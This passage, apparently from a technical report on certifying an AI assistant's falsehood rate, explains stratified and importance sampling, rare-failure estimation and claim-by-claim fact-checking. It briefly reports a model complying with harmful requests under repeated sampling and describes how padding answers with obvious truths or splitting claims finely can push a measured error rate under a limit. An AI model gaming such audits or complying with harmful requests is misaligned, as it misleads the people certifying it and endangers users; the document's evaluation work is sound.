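A random sample of messages has the same mix of subjects as the traffic, so most of the messages checked are everyday questions that the assistant nearly always gets right. The certifier can sample extra messages from subjects where errors are common or dangerous, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

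### Dividing the traffic into strata

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's claims fall into three domains:

| Domain | Share of all claims | Claims that are false | Share of all false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 0.3% | 51% |
| Professional advice | 8% | 2% | 30% |
| Current events | 2% | 5% | 19% |

The overall rate is 0.90 × 0.3% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 5%, or 0.53%. The certifier doesn't know these rates, but it can treat each domain as a **stratum**, a part of the traffic that it samples and reports separately. If stratum *h* holds a share Wₕ of all claims, and xₕ of the nₕ claims checked there are false, then

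stratified estimate = Σ Wₕ · xₕ/nₕ, summing over the strata

This estimate is unbiased for any choice of sample sizes because it weights each stratum by its share of the traffic rather than its share of the sample. Traffic shares must be measured in claims. If answers about current events are twice as long as the rest, that domain has a larger share of claims than of messages.

With pₕ as the true rate in stratum *h*, the variance of the estimate (the average squared sampling error) is

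variance = Σ Wₕ² · pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

Under **proportional allocation**, each stratum gets the same share of the sample as it has of the traffic. **Neyman allocation** instead minimizes the variance of the estimate for a fixed total sample size. It makes nₕ proportional to Wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so a stratum gets more of the sample if it is larger or if its claims are more evenly split between true and false. If some claims cost more to check, the certifier divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per claim. A stratum whose claims cost four times as much then gets half as many checks, relative to the others, as it otherwise would.

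The table compares ways to allocate 2,000 checks. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the last column assumes that about 5% of the sampled current-events claims turn out false.

| Allocation | Everyday | Professional | Current events | Standard error of the overall rate (percentage points) | Upper bound for current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,800 | 160 | 40 | 0.161 | 14.9% |
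| Neyman | 1,520 | 346 | 134 | 0.145 | 9.6% |
| Equal | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.196 | 6.6% |

A simple random sample of 2,000 has a standard error of 0.162 points, so proportional allocation hardly improves on it. Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about a fifth. The gain is modest because everyday questions produce half of the errors, so the certifier can't neglect them. Equal allocation raises the variance by 46%.

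Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similar pattern when they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They divided its answers into strata by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimate was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8. Equal allocation was worse than not stratifying because it put too many checks on confidence levels that the model rarely expressed.

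Models' stated confidence is often badly calibrated, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the certifier uses it only to sort answers into strata. The certifier could also form strata from an AI grader's predictions. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), this saves the most human checking when the grader predicts human verdicts well in some strata and poorly in others.

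### A separate bound for each domain

The assistant's overall rate of 0.53% is well below the 1% limit, but 5% of its claims about current events are false. The certificate would mislead someone who uses the assistant mainly to follow the news. A simple random sample would need about 25,000 claims to include 500 about current events, but a certifier who samples that domain separately needs only 500. This is a much bigger gain than the one-fifth reduction in variance from Neyman allocation.

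Unequal sampling complicates the overall bound. The certifier can't apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the total number of errors, because an error in one domain represents more traffic than an error in another. One safe method is to calculate a separate bound for each of the three domains, allow each a third of the 5% risk, and add the bounds weighted by traffic share. But this method can lose more precision than Neyman allocation gains. Suppose the Neyman sample contains 5, 7 and 7 errors in the three domains. The estimated overall rate is 0.56%, but the combined bound is about 1.3%, so the assistant fails. A simple random sample of 2,000 with 11 errors gives almost the same estimated rate, but its bound is 0.91%, so the assistant passes.

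Choi and colleagues use a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any mixture of error rates. They describe it as conservative, and it is far too wide when errors are rare. With 2,000 claims in proportional allocation, a one-sided version adds 2.7 percentage points to the estimate, so even a sample with no errors couldn't show that the rate is below 1%. Sharper methods exist, but the hypothetical certifier can avoid the problem by dividing its core sample of 1,941 claims among the domains in proportion to traffic and allowing twelve errors, as before. The ordinary calculation remains safe because fixing each domain's share of the sample can only reduce the chance of an error count that is low by luck. The certifier then draws extra claims from the two smaller domains and uses them only for those domains' own bounds.

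OpenAI took a step in this direction with the rates below 1% that it reported for GPT-5.2. An AI classifier had picked out prompts in five domains:

- business and marketing research
- financial and tax questions
- legal and regulatory questions
- reviewing and developing academic essays
- current events and news

Separate figures for each domain are more informative than an average, which can mask a high error rate on tax if the rate on essays is low. But these figures are observed rates, not upper bounds. If a domain's sample had 8 errors in 1,000 claims, its true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

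The five domains also aren't strictly strata, because a question about tax law could belong to two of them and a recipe belongs to none. To calculate an overall rate from them, a certifier would have to assign every prompt to exactly one domain, add a domain for everything else, and know each domain's share of the claims. The certifier would also want a medical domain. OpenAI evaluates health separately on HealthBench, whose graders score answers against a list of criteria for each example, and those scores can't be converted into a falsehood rate.

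### Sorting claims after the draw

A certifier who has already drawn a simple random sample can still use the domains. In **post-stratification**, it sorts the sampled claims into domains afterwards and weights each domain by its known share of the traffic. Suppose 2,000 random claims happen to include 60 about current events instead of the expected 40:

| Domain | Claims in the sample | False | Rate | Share of traffic |
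|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1,780 | 5 | 0.28% | 90% |
| Professional advice | 160 | 3 | 1.9% | 8% |
| Current events | 60 | 3 | 5% | 2% |

The raw rate is 11 in 2,000, or 0.55%. Post-stratification corrects for the surplus of current events and gives 0.50%.

The assistant's overall rate can also rise when people start asking about different things, even if it gets no worse in any domain. Suppose current events rise from 2% to 6% of claims before an election, and everyday questions fall by the same amount. By the same arithmetic, the overall rate goes from 0.53% to 0.72%. If current events reach 12% of claims, the overall rate reaches the 1% limit. This assumes that the new questions about current events are no harder than the old ones, which may be optimistic during an election.

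The certifier needs a classifier to sort millions of logged messages, and some of the labels will be wrong. Wrong labels don't bias the overall estimate, as long as the certifier uses the same labels to draw the sample and to calculate each domain's share. But they can distort the rate for an individual domain, because it includes claims that belong elsewhere and misses some that belong there. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 80% of the claims about current events but also puts 1% of everyday claims in that category. Everyday claims are so numerous that they make up over a third of the category, and its measured falsehood rate is 3.3% instead of 5%. The certifier should have people check a sample of the labels before it publishes a rate for "current events".

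Correcting labels only in the sample causes a different problem. Under the Neyman allocation above, each sampled everyday claim represents about four times as much traffic as each sampled current-events claim. If a fact-checker finds a false claim about an election among the everyday claims and moves it to current events, the claim gets only a quarter of the weight it should. The certifier can report the claim under its true subject but must keep its original sampling weight.

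Very small strata are also a problem, because checking twenty claims and finding no errors still leaves an upper bound of 14% on the error rate. Neyman allocation also requires a guess at each stratum's error rate, usually from a small pilot sample. If the pilot finds no errors in a domain, its estimated rate is zero and the formula gives it no further checks. The certifier should set a minimum sample for every stratum and merge those too small to support one. It should do both before seeing any verdicts, because merging afterwards would let it hide a domain's high error rate by combining that domain with a more accurate one.

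### Severe falsehoods concentrated in a small part of the traffic

Severe falsehoods probably cluster in a few subjects, such as medicines, so the case for oversampling looks stronger here. Suppose the assistant gives a million answers, of which 25 contain a severe falsehood. That is a quarter of what the severe standard allows. A classifier has marked 1% of the queries as risky, and the answers to them contain 20 of the 25:

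| Part of the traffic | Answers | Severe falsehoods | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The certifier checks 5,000 answers from each part. A risky answer has an inclusion probability of 1/2, and any other answer has one of 1/198. To undo this imbalance, the certifier uses **inverse-probability weighting**, in which each sampled answer counts as 1 divided by its inclusion probability. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer *i* contains a severe falsehood and 0 if it doesn't, let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, and let *N* be the number of answers in the whole traffic. Then

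estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summing over the sampled answers

This is correct on average because answer *i* enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then contributes yᵢ/πᵢ, so its expected contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The stratified estimate is a special case in which every item in a stratum has the same inclusion probability. In monetary-unit sampling, the probability is proportional to an item's recorded value.

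The estimate is correct on average, but a single audit can be far off. The certifier will find about 10 severe falsehoods among the risky answers, and each counts as 2, for a total of 20. It has a 2.5% chance of finding one among the other answers, which would count as 198. So in about 39 audits out of 40, the estimate is near 0.2 in 10,000, which is slightly too low. In the remaining audit, it is about 2.2 in 10,000, more than twice the limit. The other answers contain a fifth of the severe falsehoods but produce 98% of the variance.

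If the sample of 5,000 answers from the rest contains no severe falsehood, it shows only that the rate there is below about 6 in 10,000, which is six times the limit. The normal approximation again treats that rate as known to be zero, and gives an upper bound of about 0.27 in 10,000 for the whole traffic. Capping the large weights, a common way to stabilize such estimates, would make the problem worse, because the assistant would look safest in the part that the certifier had examined least.

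A valid test has to bound the falsehood rate in both the risky part of the traffic and the rest. The certifier could allot half of the allowance of 1 in 10,000 to each. Because the risky part is 1% of the traffic, its rate must then be below 1 in 200, and the rate in the rest must be below about 1 in 20,000. The assistant has to pass both tests, so the risk of a wrongful pass stays at 5%.

The risky part requires far fewer checks than the rest. The certifier can check 3,000 answers there and allow up to eight with a severe falsehood, and this assistant would pass about 85% of the time. For the rest, the zero-error formula requires 59,914 answers, all without a severe falsehood. The assistant has a 74% chance of passing that test and a 63% chance of passing both.

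A simple random sample of the same size, about 63,000 answers, does better. The certifier can allow two severe falsehoods, and the assistant passes 79% of the time. Dividing the allowance differently would narrow the gap, but any division would still require a large sample from the rest of the traffic. Oversampling is still useful for measuring the risky part. If the 3,000 risky answers contain six severe falsehoods, the certifier can report that the rate there is below 0.4%. A simple random sample would need 300,000 answers to include as many risky ones.

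The certifier still has to sample the queries that the classifier doesn't mark as risky. It can't know that the risky part contains 80% of the severe falsehoods unless it also measures how many are in the rest. For example, a question about cleaning a bathroom may not look risky, but an answer that recommends mixing two cleaning products could injure someone.

### Rare answers to a single query

A language model can also give different answers to the same query. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the model names a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers. The audit's overall rate already accounts for this variation, because the certifier draws queries at random and takes one answer to each. But if 100,000 people ask that question each day, about ten will get a dangerous dose, so a certifier may want to measure the risk for that query alone. Measuring it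 by direct sampling would take tens of thousands of answers.

**Importance sampling** takes fewer. The certifier draws answers from a **proposal model**, an altered copy of the assistant that gives bad answers more often, and weights each one to correct for the change. If p(y) is the probability that the assistant gives answer *y*, and q(y) is the probability that the proposal model gives it, then

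chance of a bad answer = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)], summing over all bad answers

The certifier therefore draws answers from the proposal model, counts each bad one as p(y)/q(y), and divides the total by the number of answers drawn. Suppose the assistant gives one particular wrong dose with probability 1 in 10,000, and the proposal model gives it half the time. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal model, about 500 give that dose, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is about 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the assistant's actual rate.

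Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests. They first showed that checking a single answer per request can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

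They also had another model reword the requests without changing the meaning, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A reassuring result for one wording of the question about the child's dose would therefore be weak evidence that the model will answer the next parent's wording correctly.

The method can also handle rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained proposal models for 319 rare events, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of runs.

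For one event about as rare as the severe standard's 1 in 10,000, direct sampling needed about 29,000 texts to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while the trained proposal needed 256. Including training, however, the trained proposal used more than twice as much computing power. It might still be worthwhile in a falsehood audit, because people would have fewer answers to check, but an estimate within a factor of ten is much too coarse to decide a pass or fail.

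### What the proposal model misses

Suppose the assistant can get the child's dose wrong in two ways. It gives wrong dose A with probability 1 in 10,000 and wrong dose B with probability 4 in 10,000, so the true error rate is 5 in 10,000. The proposal model gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. A certifier who draws 1,000 answers from the proposal model will almost certainly not see B, and will estimate the rate at about 1 in 10,000, a fifth of the truth. In about 1% of audits, B does appear, counts as 40 errors, and pushes the estimate to about 4%, which is 80 times too high. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every audit makes the assistant look safer than it is.

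This happened in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), which estimated how often versions of the model Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code and compared the estimates with direct counts. On one task, the direct count gave a failure rate of about 1 in 8,300. Importance sampling gave about 1 in 640,000, because the sample from the altered model contained none of the failing programs found in the direct count. The upper end of the 95% interval calculated from that sample was only a fiftieth of the true rate. On another task, a single rare failure raised the estimate to 11 times the direct count.

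If these had been severe falsehoods, the first model would have exceeded the limit of 1 in 10,000, but its estimated rate would have been about one-sixtieth of that limit. More samples from the same proposal model wouldn't have helped much, and nothing in the calculation indicated a problem. Yang and colleagues likewise caution that the observed weights can't certify that the proposal model covers unobserved failures.

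Reichherzer and colleagues' preferred method measures the failure rate in an altered model where failures are common, works out how fast the rate falls as the alteration is undone, and extrapolates back to the original model. Its estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of 41 cases. On the task where importance sampling was furthest off, this method overestimated the rate by only 31%. But its estimate was about eight times too low on another task, and the method relies on the failure rate continuing to fall at the same pace.

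Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end badly, copy some from the sparsely filled groups, and drop some from the crowded ones. They adjust the answers' weights so that each group still represents the same total probability. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it vary more from run to run.

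They tested the method on toxic text from a small story-writing model, for an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Over 40 runs, the average estimates of their three best designs were within 5% of the reference value, compared with 10.5% and 34.7% for two methods that use proposals. But individual runs varied widely. In the two most efficient designs, the standard deviation of a single run was more than one and a half times the estimate, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

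The samples can still be used after a definition changes, which may be the method's more useful property. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text after the run, estimates from their best designs stayed within about 2% of the reference value, while the older samples from the two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low. A certifier who later broadens the definition of a severe falsehood would have the same problem with an old proposal model.

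The best way to compare such methods depends on which mistakes matter. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that some methods give an estimate of exactly zero when they find no failure, and that two common accuracy scores break down at zero. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be larger for underestimates than for overestimates. It is a **proper scoring rule**, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an honest estimate.

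Parulekar and Liu applied the penalty to tiny models of one, two and four layers, and the ranking of methods depended on how the penalty was set. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method was best on two of the models and tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A certifier concerned about wrongly passing a model should use the heavier penalty on underestimates, and should choose it before comparing methods.

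### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The methods above estimate a probability for one query or one fixed set of inputs, but a deployed assistant will receive queries that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of them from a small sample. For each test query they measure the probability *p* that the model behaves badly, even if it usually doesn't, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the share with a score above ψ follows roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

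log(share of queries above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line. They can then use 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst query in 100,000 will be.

Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sizes and models, that share fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. This accuracy is enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a certifier needs an upper bound that is too low in at most 5% of audits. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

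Hardly any of this work has involved falsehoods. Jones and colleagues studied dangerous instructions and power-seeking. Liu and colleagues included requests for disinformation, but there the model fails by writing a falsehood on request, not by making a mistake. The closest test is a smaller experiment by Angell and colleagues, who estimated hallucination rates for two small models on 20 leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, but an AI judge decided what counted as a hallucination. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because typical ones would have produced too few hallucinations to measure directly, and left ordinary use to future work.

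Honest mistakes may be especially hard for a proposal model to reproduce. A copy altered to invent things more often may make wild claims, while the real assistant's most dangerous error is repeating an outdated dose from a web page it relies on. The certifier would also need the probability of each answer under both models, which usually requires access to the assistant's internals. The calculation is harder still if the assistant searches the web.

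The hypothetical certifier therefore uses these methods only to look for dangerous answers. If a proposal model produces one, the certifier can check how often, if ever, the assistant gives the same answer. If it produces none, the certifier still needs tens of thousands of answers from the assistant itself.

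## Checking an answer claim by claim

To count the false claims in a sample of answers, checkers usually break each answer into separate claims and look for evidence on each one. But two careful checkers can split the same answer differently, or treat missing evidence differently, and either difference can change whether an assistant meets the 1% limit.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks the hypothetical assistant how to walk to Orrin Island (an invented place) and gets this answer:

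> Orrin Island is the prettiest spot on this coast. It has about 40 residents, and people have lived there since the 1200s. Its lighthouse, which the engineer James Hale built in 1871, is the tallest in the county, and the last keeper had a tame seal. You can walk to the island over the causeway, which is safe until an hour before high tide.

The checker drops the first sentence, which is an opinion, and splits the rest into eight claims:

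| Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin Island has about 40 residents | The latest census counted 41 | True |
| People have lived on Orrin Island since the 1200s | Church records list families there from 1240 onwards | True |
| James Hale built the lighthouse on Orrin Island | The lighthouse authority's history names Hale | True |
| The lighthouse on Orrin Island dates from 1871 | The same history gives 1817 | False, minor |
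| The lighthouse on Orrin Island is the tallest in the county | Two official lists measure height differently and disagree | Unclear |
| The last keeper of the lighthouse on Orrin Island had a tame seal | No source mentions a seal | Unsupported |
| People can walk to Orrin Island over a causeway | The council's website describes the crossing | True |
| The Orrin Island causeway is safe until an hour before high tide | The council closes it three hours before high tide | False, severe |

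At least two of the eight claims (25%) are false. If the claims about the lighthouse's height and the seal are also false, the share is 50%.

Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "its lighthouse" becomes "the lighthouse on Orrin Island", but the wording should otherwise stay the same. A language model splitting the answer may correct a mistake as it does so, and if it changes an incorrect 1871 to the correct 1817, the checker will mark the claim true. The instructions in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore require the model to copy each claim exactly as the answer states it, even if it is implausible or contradicts another claim.

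*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for a list of extracted claims: whether the answer makes each claim, whether the list covers everything checkable, and whether each claim keeps the context that could change its verdict. The paper's tool, Claimify, also flags sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. When *DeepFact* (2026) compared an AI checker with the labels in three existing benchmarks, some of the checker's apparent mistakes were due to ambiguous or subjective statements.

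The search for evidence should not depend too much on the answer. A search for "Orrin causeway safe an hour before high tide" may turn up a page that repeats the error, perhaps the same page the assistant relied on. Searching only for "Orrin Island" avoids this but can miss the council's tide table. Running both searches and giving official sources more weight is safer.

The checker rates the severity of each error last, taking the user's question into account. The wrong date for the lighthouse is harmless, but an error about the causeway could endanger this user, who plans to walk across it.

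### From FActScore to current methods

FActScore (2023) automated this procedure for biographies. It uses a language model to split each biography into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. In 2024, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, and VeriScore left out unverifiable statements. FIRE (2025) keeps searching until it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore (2025) uses one trained model to extract and judge claims together.

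*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) compares these methods with a new one, also called EAVer. It is a small model that groups related claims, searches only when it isn't confident about a group, and keeps notes so that it can use one search to check several claims. The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-annotated answers. Extraction is scored from 0 to 100, and a method loses points for missing claims on the benchmark's list or adding claims that aren't on it.

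| Method | Searches per answer | Extraction score | Unsupported claims that it passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 31.0 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 56.8 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 46.6 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 32.0 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 46.1 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.2 | 36% |

The extraction scores partly reflect style, because Zheng and colleagues matched claims by the similarity of their wording. A method that splits answers more finely than the annotators did will score badly even if it misses nothing. The last column is more worrying, because even a checker that passes 36% of false claims could make an assistant with a true falsehood rate of 1.5% appear to be under the 1% limit. A stronger model might do better, though Claude Opus 4.8 still passed 42% when working without search. EAVer saves effort mainly by not searching when it is confident, which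 is also risky in an audit because it may be confident about the same popular misconceptions as the assistant.

Stronger models are much better at extraction. On claims from scientific peer reviews, *Peerify* (2026) reports extraction scores of 91.5 for GPT-5-mini and 70.7 for the small model Qwen3-4B, mostly because the small model misses more claims. How much this matters depends on the standard. If the missed claims are as accurate as the rest, the claim-level rate doesn't change. But an answer with a severe falsehood is counted as having none if the extractor misses that claim. An extractor that misses a tenth of severe falsehoods would make a rate of 1.1 in 10,000 appear to be 0.99, just inside the limit.

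OpenAI checked GPT-5's answers claim by claim in two steps, using prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of machine-written questions that ask for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. First, the model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer as self-contained sentences, leaving out repeats. Then o3 received the claims in batches of ten, with the original prompt and answer, and used a browser to mark each claim true, false or unsure. It could run up to three searches per claim and had to supply links and excerpts as evidence. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

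The second step includes the original answer to guard against mistakes in splitting it into claims. If the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the answer itself, o3 must not count an error. OpenAI's first step keeps only claims whose subject appears in the prompt or is related to it. This rule is less suitable for an audit because it could remove a dangerous aside along with some padding. The hypothetical certifier keeps every claim that a reader might act on.

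OpenAI checked a separate grader, which it used on ChatGPT traffic, against human judgments, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. But people judged only the claims that the grader had already extracted, so the comparison could not show whether the grader had missed any.

### How splitting and padding change the rate

If the checker had treated each sentence about Orrin Island as one claim, two of three would have been false, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence false. Of the eight claims above, two are false. A checker who split the answer more finely could also count the claims that James Hale was an engineer, that the island has a lighthouse, that the lighthouse had a keeper, and that the island has a causeway. Then only two of twelve would be false, though the answer hasn't changed.

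The same thing can happen to an audit. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 false claims:

| | Checkable claims | False claims | Claim-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers and splitting rules | 8,000 | 100 | 1.25% |
| Finer splitting, 12 claims per answer | 12,000 | 100 | 0.83% |
| Three obvious truths added to each answer | 11,000 | 100 | 0.91% |

The assistant is over the 1% limit in the first row and under it in the other two. The limit therefore means little unless the certifier also publishes the splitting rules.

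Splitting an answer into finer claims doesn't always lower the share that are unsupported. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, written by twelve older language models. The methods produced between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography on average, and the share of supported claims ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Yet the coarsest and finest methods both gave 33.0%. About two-thirds of the claims lacked support, so finer splitting probably added unsupported claims along with supported ones. When errors are isolated details in a mostly correct answer, most of the extra claims should be true.

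The lowest figure, 24.1%, came from a method that split each sentence by its grammar and produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". About 14% of its claims had no support in the sentence they came from, so mistakes in the splitting were counted as errors in the biographies. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original text doesn't make.

One way to split answers into claims consistently is to use fixed rules instead of a language model. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts a new claim at punctuation marks and at common words such as "the" or "of". It always splits a text the same way and takes 0.2% of the time a model needs to write the answer. But answers averaging 97 characters yielded about five claims each, and a fragment of a few words often can't be checked alone. An audit will probably do better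 with a language model whose version and instructions the certifier fixes in advance, plus a person who reviews a sample of the splits.

Fixed splitting rules don't stop padding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to repeat themselves or state the obvious could have over 80% of their claims marked as supported while conveying almost no knowledge. Their remedy removes any claim that follows from another one on the list and favours claims that say something. It measures how informative a claim *c* is by how surprising it would be to someone who knows only some trivial background facts *H*, such as that the subject of a biography is a person:

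informativeness of c = −log P(c | H)

A claim has zero informativeness if the background facts make it certain, so "Joe Biden is a human" earns no credit, however often the model repeats it. A certifier who filters claims by informativeness has to rely on another model's estimate of what is surprising, and should filter the claims before anyone checks them.

A long answer can also get its main point wrong and still score well, a problem that labeling claims by importance addresses. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took paragraph-length answers to questions with a single correct answer and falsified the key fact, for instance by calling Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. This lowered the share of supported claims only from 82.6% to 76.6%. They also had a model label the claims vital to answering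 the question, and found that falsifying the key fact raised the share of answers with an unsupported vital claim from 45% to 90%.

The 45% for unaltered answers is high, and a certifier would want to know how much of it came from real errors and how much from problems with the labels or the evidence. Still, the comparison is a good reason to publish a response-level rate for vital claims alongside the claim-level rate.

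### Claims that nobody can settle

The tame seal on Orrin Island is a typical invented detail. No source contradicts it, because nobody would write that the keeper had no seal. If the checker counts claims that sources don't settle as true, the assistant can freely invent obscure details. Counting them as false penalizes the assistant for knowing things that few people have written down, and leaving them out assumes that they are about as accurate as the rest.

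FActScore gives only two verdicts, supported and not supported, so it can't distinguish an unsupported claim from a false one. The difference can be enormous. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and moved on to the subjects that each article linked to, so articles many links away tend to be about obscurer subjects. The public audit, as Saeed and Razniewski (2026) describe in *LLMPEDIA*, covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. An AI grader marked a claim false only if the evidence contradicted it. The table shows results for subjects with a Wikipedia article:

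| Links from the starting article | True | False (best case) | Unverifiable | False if every unverifiable claim is false (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Random sample of all articles | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 31.6% |

The first row covers only ten subjects, but the trend after it is clear. The share of claims that Wikipedia contradicts never exceeds 2%, while the share it neither supports nor contradicts rises to 43%. For subjects six links out, the true falsehood rate could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, even if every verdict is correct. This range excludes subjects without a Wikipedia article, which make up about half of those sampled at that distance. Counting all claims about them as unverifiable would raise the upper end to about 71%.

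The data don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model states no more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that there is only less evidence to check its claims against. With less evidence, a checker will catch fewer false claims even if the model makes more of them. Among the claims that Wikipedia did settle, the average false share rose from 1.3% at two links to 3.5% at six. According to the more cautious companion paper, obscure knowledge can't be distinguished from plausible invention on this evidence.

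More searching can narrow the range. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and didn't settle the other six, so the falsehood rate was between 0% and 60%. A selected set of other websites supported five of those six, which lowered the maximum to 10%.

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by leaving out difficult claims. Dentan and colleagues dropped their "neutral" label because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, then discarded nearly a quarter of the answers because two AI graders disagreed on at least one claim. This is reasonable for comparing methods on clear cases, but an audit that did the same would measure the falsehood rate only for the claims that are easiest to check.

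The hypothetical certifier keeps every specific factual claim, even if nobody can find evidence for it. If a more thorough search doesn't settle a claim, the certifier counts it as false, because the developer bears the burden of proof. The 1,941-claim plan allows twelve errors, so if the checkers find five false claims, the assistant can still pass with up to seven unsettled ones. It would fail if anywhere near 30% of its claims were unsettled, as in the encyclopedia audit. But ordinary users probably ask about better-documented subjects, and an assistant that searches the web has usually read a page that a checker can find.

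The zero-error plan for the severe standard allows no unsettled claims that would be dangerous if false. The certifier should refer any such claim to a specialist, such as a pharmacist, who may have access to evidence that a web search misses.

### Errors that a list of claims doesn't show

An answer can mislead even if every claim on the list is true. "You can walk to Orrin Island over the causeway" is true, but if the answer doesn't mention the tide, a reader could easily think the crossing is always safe. Two true sentences can also combine to suggest something false. "The council repaired the causeway in May. Nobody has drowned there since" suggests that the repair made the crossing safer, even if nobody had drowned in the fifty years before it.

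Splitting can also hide bad reasoning. If the extractor splits "The lighthouse closed in 1990 because ships had stopped using the harbour" into only two claims, that the lighthouse closed in 1990 and that ships had stopped using the harbour, both may be true even though the lighthouse closed for some other reason. The extractor has to list the causal link as a third claim.

A fact-checker can catch many of these errors by reading the whole answer after seeing the list of claims, then adding anything else a reasonable reader would believe from it. "The causeway is safe at any time" would then be added to the list and counted as a severe falsehood. The certifier should have people do this for every sampled answer on a dangerous subject, because an extractor can't copy a claim that the text only implies.

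Omissions that don't imply anything false are harder to count. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact from an answer instead of falsifying it, the share of supported claims didn't fall. Listing the facts a good answer needs, then checking how many were present, worked better. For questions with a single answer, the average share of vital facts present fell from 52% to 27% when the key fact was missing. For open-ended questions, it fell only from 41% to 30%, partly because it is unclear which facts a biography, for example, must include. Incomplete answers of this kind matter more for the usefulness floor than for the falsehood rate.

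Citations need a separate check, because an answer can attribute a true statement to a source that doesn't exist or that says something else. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a report can score well on quality even when individual citations can't be verified. The extraction step in *Features as Rewards* (2026) lists citations along with names, dates and numbers, and a citation passes only if it is real and the answer uses it correctly in context.

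But counting citations as claims would create another kind of padding. If an answer has eight claims and a correct link for each, counting the links halves its falsehood rate. The certifier should therefore report a separate error rate for citations. An invented citation can still count under the severe standard. A lawyer who cites a precedent in court that the assistant made up could face serious consequences, even if the legal point is correct.

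## Handling disagreement among human fact-checkers

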